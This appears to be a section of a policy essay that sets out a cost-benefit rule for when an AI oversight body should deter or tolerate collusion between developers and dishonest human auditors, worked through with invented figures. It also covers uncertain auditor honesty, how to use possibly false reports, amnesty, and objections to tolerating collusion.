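An oversight body can decide whether to deter collusion by comparing the cost with the harm it would prevent. Let h be the share of auditors who are honest, f the share of systems that are faulty, d the share of faults an honest auditor catches, H the average harm from a missed fault, and c the cost of deterrence per audit. If auditors are assigned at random and dishonest ones pass everything, deterrence is worth its cost when

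(1 − h) × f × d × H > c

The first three terms give the chance that an audit would miss a fault only because the auditor was dishonest. If h is 90%, f is 20% and d is 80%, that chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6%. If deterrence costs $500,000 per audit, it pays for itself when a missed fault does more than about $31 million of harm. All the numbers in this section are invented.

The break-even harm falls if deterrence becomes cheaper. The partial checks in the earlier example, which cost $120,000 per audit, would lower it to $7.5 million. The break-even harm rises if deterrence works only some of the time. If spending $500,000 per audit made only half of the dishonest auditors honest, the break-even harm would double to about $63 million.

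How much collusion to tolerate also depends on who chooses the auditor. If developers with faulty systems seek out dishonest auditors, the calculation has to use the share of faulty systems that those auditors examine in place of 1 − h. The break-even harm falls from $31 million to about $6 million if they examine half of the faulty systems, and to about $3 million if they examine all of them. A body that can't stop auditor shopping should therefore tolerate much less collusion.

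The table applies the rule to different duties, with 90% of auditors honest and deterrence costing $500,000 per audit.

| What the auditor checks | Systems with a fault | Faults an honest auditor catches | Average harm from a missed fault | Harm prevented per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation | 20% | 80% | $200,000 | $3,200 |
| Costly errors in business software | 20% | 80% | $10 million | $160,000 |
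| Security of sensitive customer data | 20% | 80% | $100 million | $1.6 million |
| Safeguards against a catastrophe | 1% | 40% | $10 billion | $4 million |

The body should tolerate collusion over the first two and deter it over the last two. It can apply different policies within one audit. For example, it could accept the auditor's word that the documents are complete and still back-check the tests of catastrophic risk.

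The harm figure has to account for the chance that a fault never causes damage, so the $10 billion in the last row could represent a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The rule also gives one loss of $10 billion the same weight as a thousand losses of $10 million. A society that might not recover from the single large loss should give it more weight.

Even when a flaw could cause a catastrophe, deterring collusion isn't always the best use of money. If honest auditors could find only 5% of the dangerous flaws, deterring collusion would prevent $500,000 of harm per audit, exactly what it costs. Spending the money on better tests might do more good.

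### When nobody knows how many auditors are honest

The oversight body rarely knows h, the share of auditors who are honest, but it may not need to. If it is sure that h is between 60% and 99%, the break-even harm in the main example is between about $8 million and $313 million. It can then tolerate collusion over harms below that range and deter collusion over harms above it. It needs a better estimate of h only for harms within the range.

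When deciding whether to tolerate collusion, the regulator should use the average share of dishonest auditors across the possibilities, not the share it thinks most likely. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that 2% of auditors are dishonest and a 30% chance that half are. If it used the 2% figure, it would deter collusion only when the harm exceeded $156 million. But the average is 16.4%, so the right threshold is about $19 million.

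Back-checks can improve the estimate only slowly. If a tenth of auditors are dishonest, a fifth of systems are faulty, and a check exposes a false report half the time, about one check in a hundred will expose one. Even after 100 checks, the body would have a 37% chance of having found none. It would learn more by planting faults, because a dishonest auditor would then have something to hide in every test, provided the auditor expected a reward for hiding it.

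With only three auditors, h is better read as the chance that a particular auditor is honest. The average is calculated the same way, but the results vary more. One dishonest auditor among three could examine a third of all systems for years. The body therefore has more to gain from investigating each auditor than from estimating how honest auditors are in general.

### Using reports that might be false

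An oversight body that tolerates some collusion has to change how it uses audit reports. In the earlier example, a pass from a randomly assigned auditor lowered the estimated chance of a serious fault from 20% to 6.5%, while a pass from an auditor the developer had chosen might not lower it at all. The body should publish estimates like these so that customers know how much to rely on a pass. A reported fault deserves more weight than a pass, at least if the auditor has evidence for it and earns nothing by inventing faults.

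The body can also use the reports to decide which systems to inspect instead of which to approve. If a pass were a licence to release, the 56 faulty systems among the 856 that passed in the random-matching example would all go into use. Suppose instead that a public team has time to inspect 100 systems and finds 80% of the faults in those it inspects. If it chose them at random from the systems that passed, it would find about five faults.

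The team could do better by looking at which auditors passed the systems. If each auditor had done 30 audits, an honest one would have about a 0.5% chance of finding no faults, so the team could inspect the 100 systems passed by auditors who never reported any. It would find about 16 faults. This method suits hiring software, where auditors examine many similar systems. It would work badly for the leading AI developers, who commission too few audits to reveal such a pattern.

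A developer should not gain legal protection from an audit report that might be false. If passing an audit saved a developer an average of $30 million in damages, it could afford to offer the auditor up to $30 million more for a passing report, and its victims would lose their compensation. SB 813's final text avoids this by treating an audit only as evidence. But a voluntary scheme like the one Scholl criticises needs to attract developers, and few companies will pay for an audit that doesn't benefit them. A government could offer protection that ends if the report is proved false, although victims might then have to spend years proving it.

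For the most serious risks, a public team should repeat the most important tests, whatever the private auditor reported. This is affordable if the team concentrates on a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaves the documentation to others. The team can still use the private report to see what the auditor has already tried.

The body should be careful about offering an amnesty to people who confess. A developer that pays for a false report normally can't go to court if the auditor takes the money and reports the fault anyway. Burguet and colleagues describe research showing that leniency for those who report bribery can make such deals enforceable. If the developer can expose the auditor without being punished, it can believably threaten to do so if the auditor breaks the deal. An amnesty could still uncover many past bribes, so the body has to weigh those against the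 new ones it might make possible.

### Objections to tolerance

Scholl's main worry is that audits will give the public a false sense of safety. Tolerating collusion makes this worse if people treat every pass as a guarantee. In the random-matching example, a passed system is about a third as likely to be faulty as an unaudited one. But if four times as many people use a system once it has passed, more people will end up with a faulty system than if there had been no audit. Publishing error rates would help only those who read them. The oversight body could also bar developers from advertising a pass as government approval. If people still rely too much on passes, the body should use a higher figure for the harm from a missed fault, which lowers the amount of collusion it can tolerate.

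The break-even rule also treats the share of honest auditors as fixed, but tolerating collusion may reduce it. Honest auditors lose clients to lenient ones and eventually close or become lenient too. Burguet and colleagues discuss how corruption can become a stable feature of a society because it is more profitable when more people do it. *A Principal-Agent Model of Corruption* cites the economist Lui, whose model assumes that corruption is harder to detect and deter once a larger share of officials are corrupt.

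Suppose a missed fault does $20 million of harm. With 10% of auditors dishonest, deterrence prevents $320,000 of harm per audit and costs $500,000, so the oversight body tolerates collusion. If the dishonest share then grows by five percentage points a year, after two years deterrence would prevent $640,000 of harm per audit, more than its original cost. But if corrupt auditors had meanwhile learned to cover for one another, deterrence might now cost $800,000. The body would then have been better off paying for deterrence at the start, even though it cost more than the harm it prevented at the time.

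Random assignment weakens this objection because lenient auditors can't take work from strict ones. Honest auditors might still leave if they saw others getting rich from bribes. The body should therefore keep some random back-checks even where it tolerates collusion, and start deterring collusion as soon as the share of dishonest auditors seems to be growing. Where developers choose their auditors, the objection is strong enough that the body should tolerate collusion only over minor duties.

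The public may also lose respect for an agency that knows some companies pay for falsified reports and tolerates it. But every agency with a limited budget leaves some offences undetected, and few people conclude that tax evasion is acceptable because the authorities don't audit everyone. An AI oversight body can defend its policy if it publishes how many reports it checks, explains its reasons, and prosecutes the fraud it finds.
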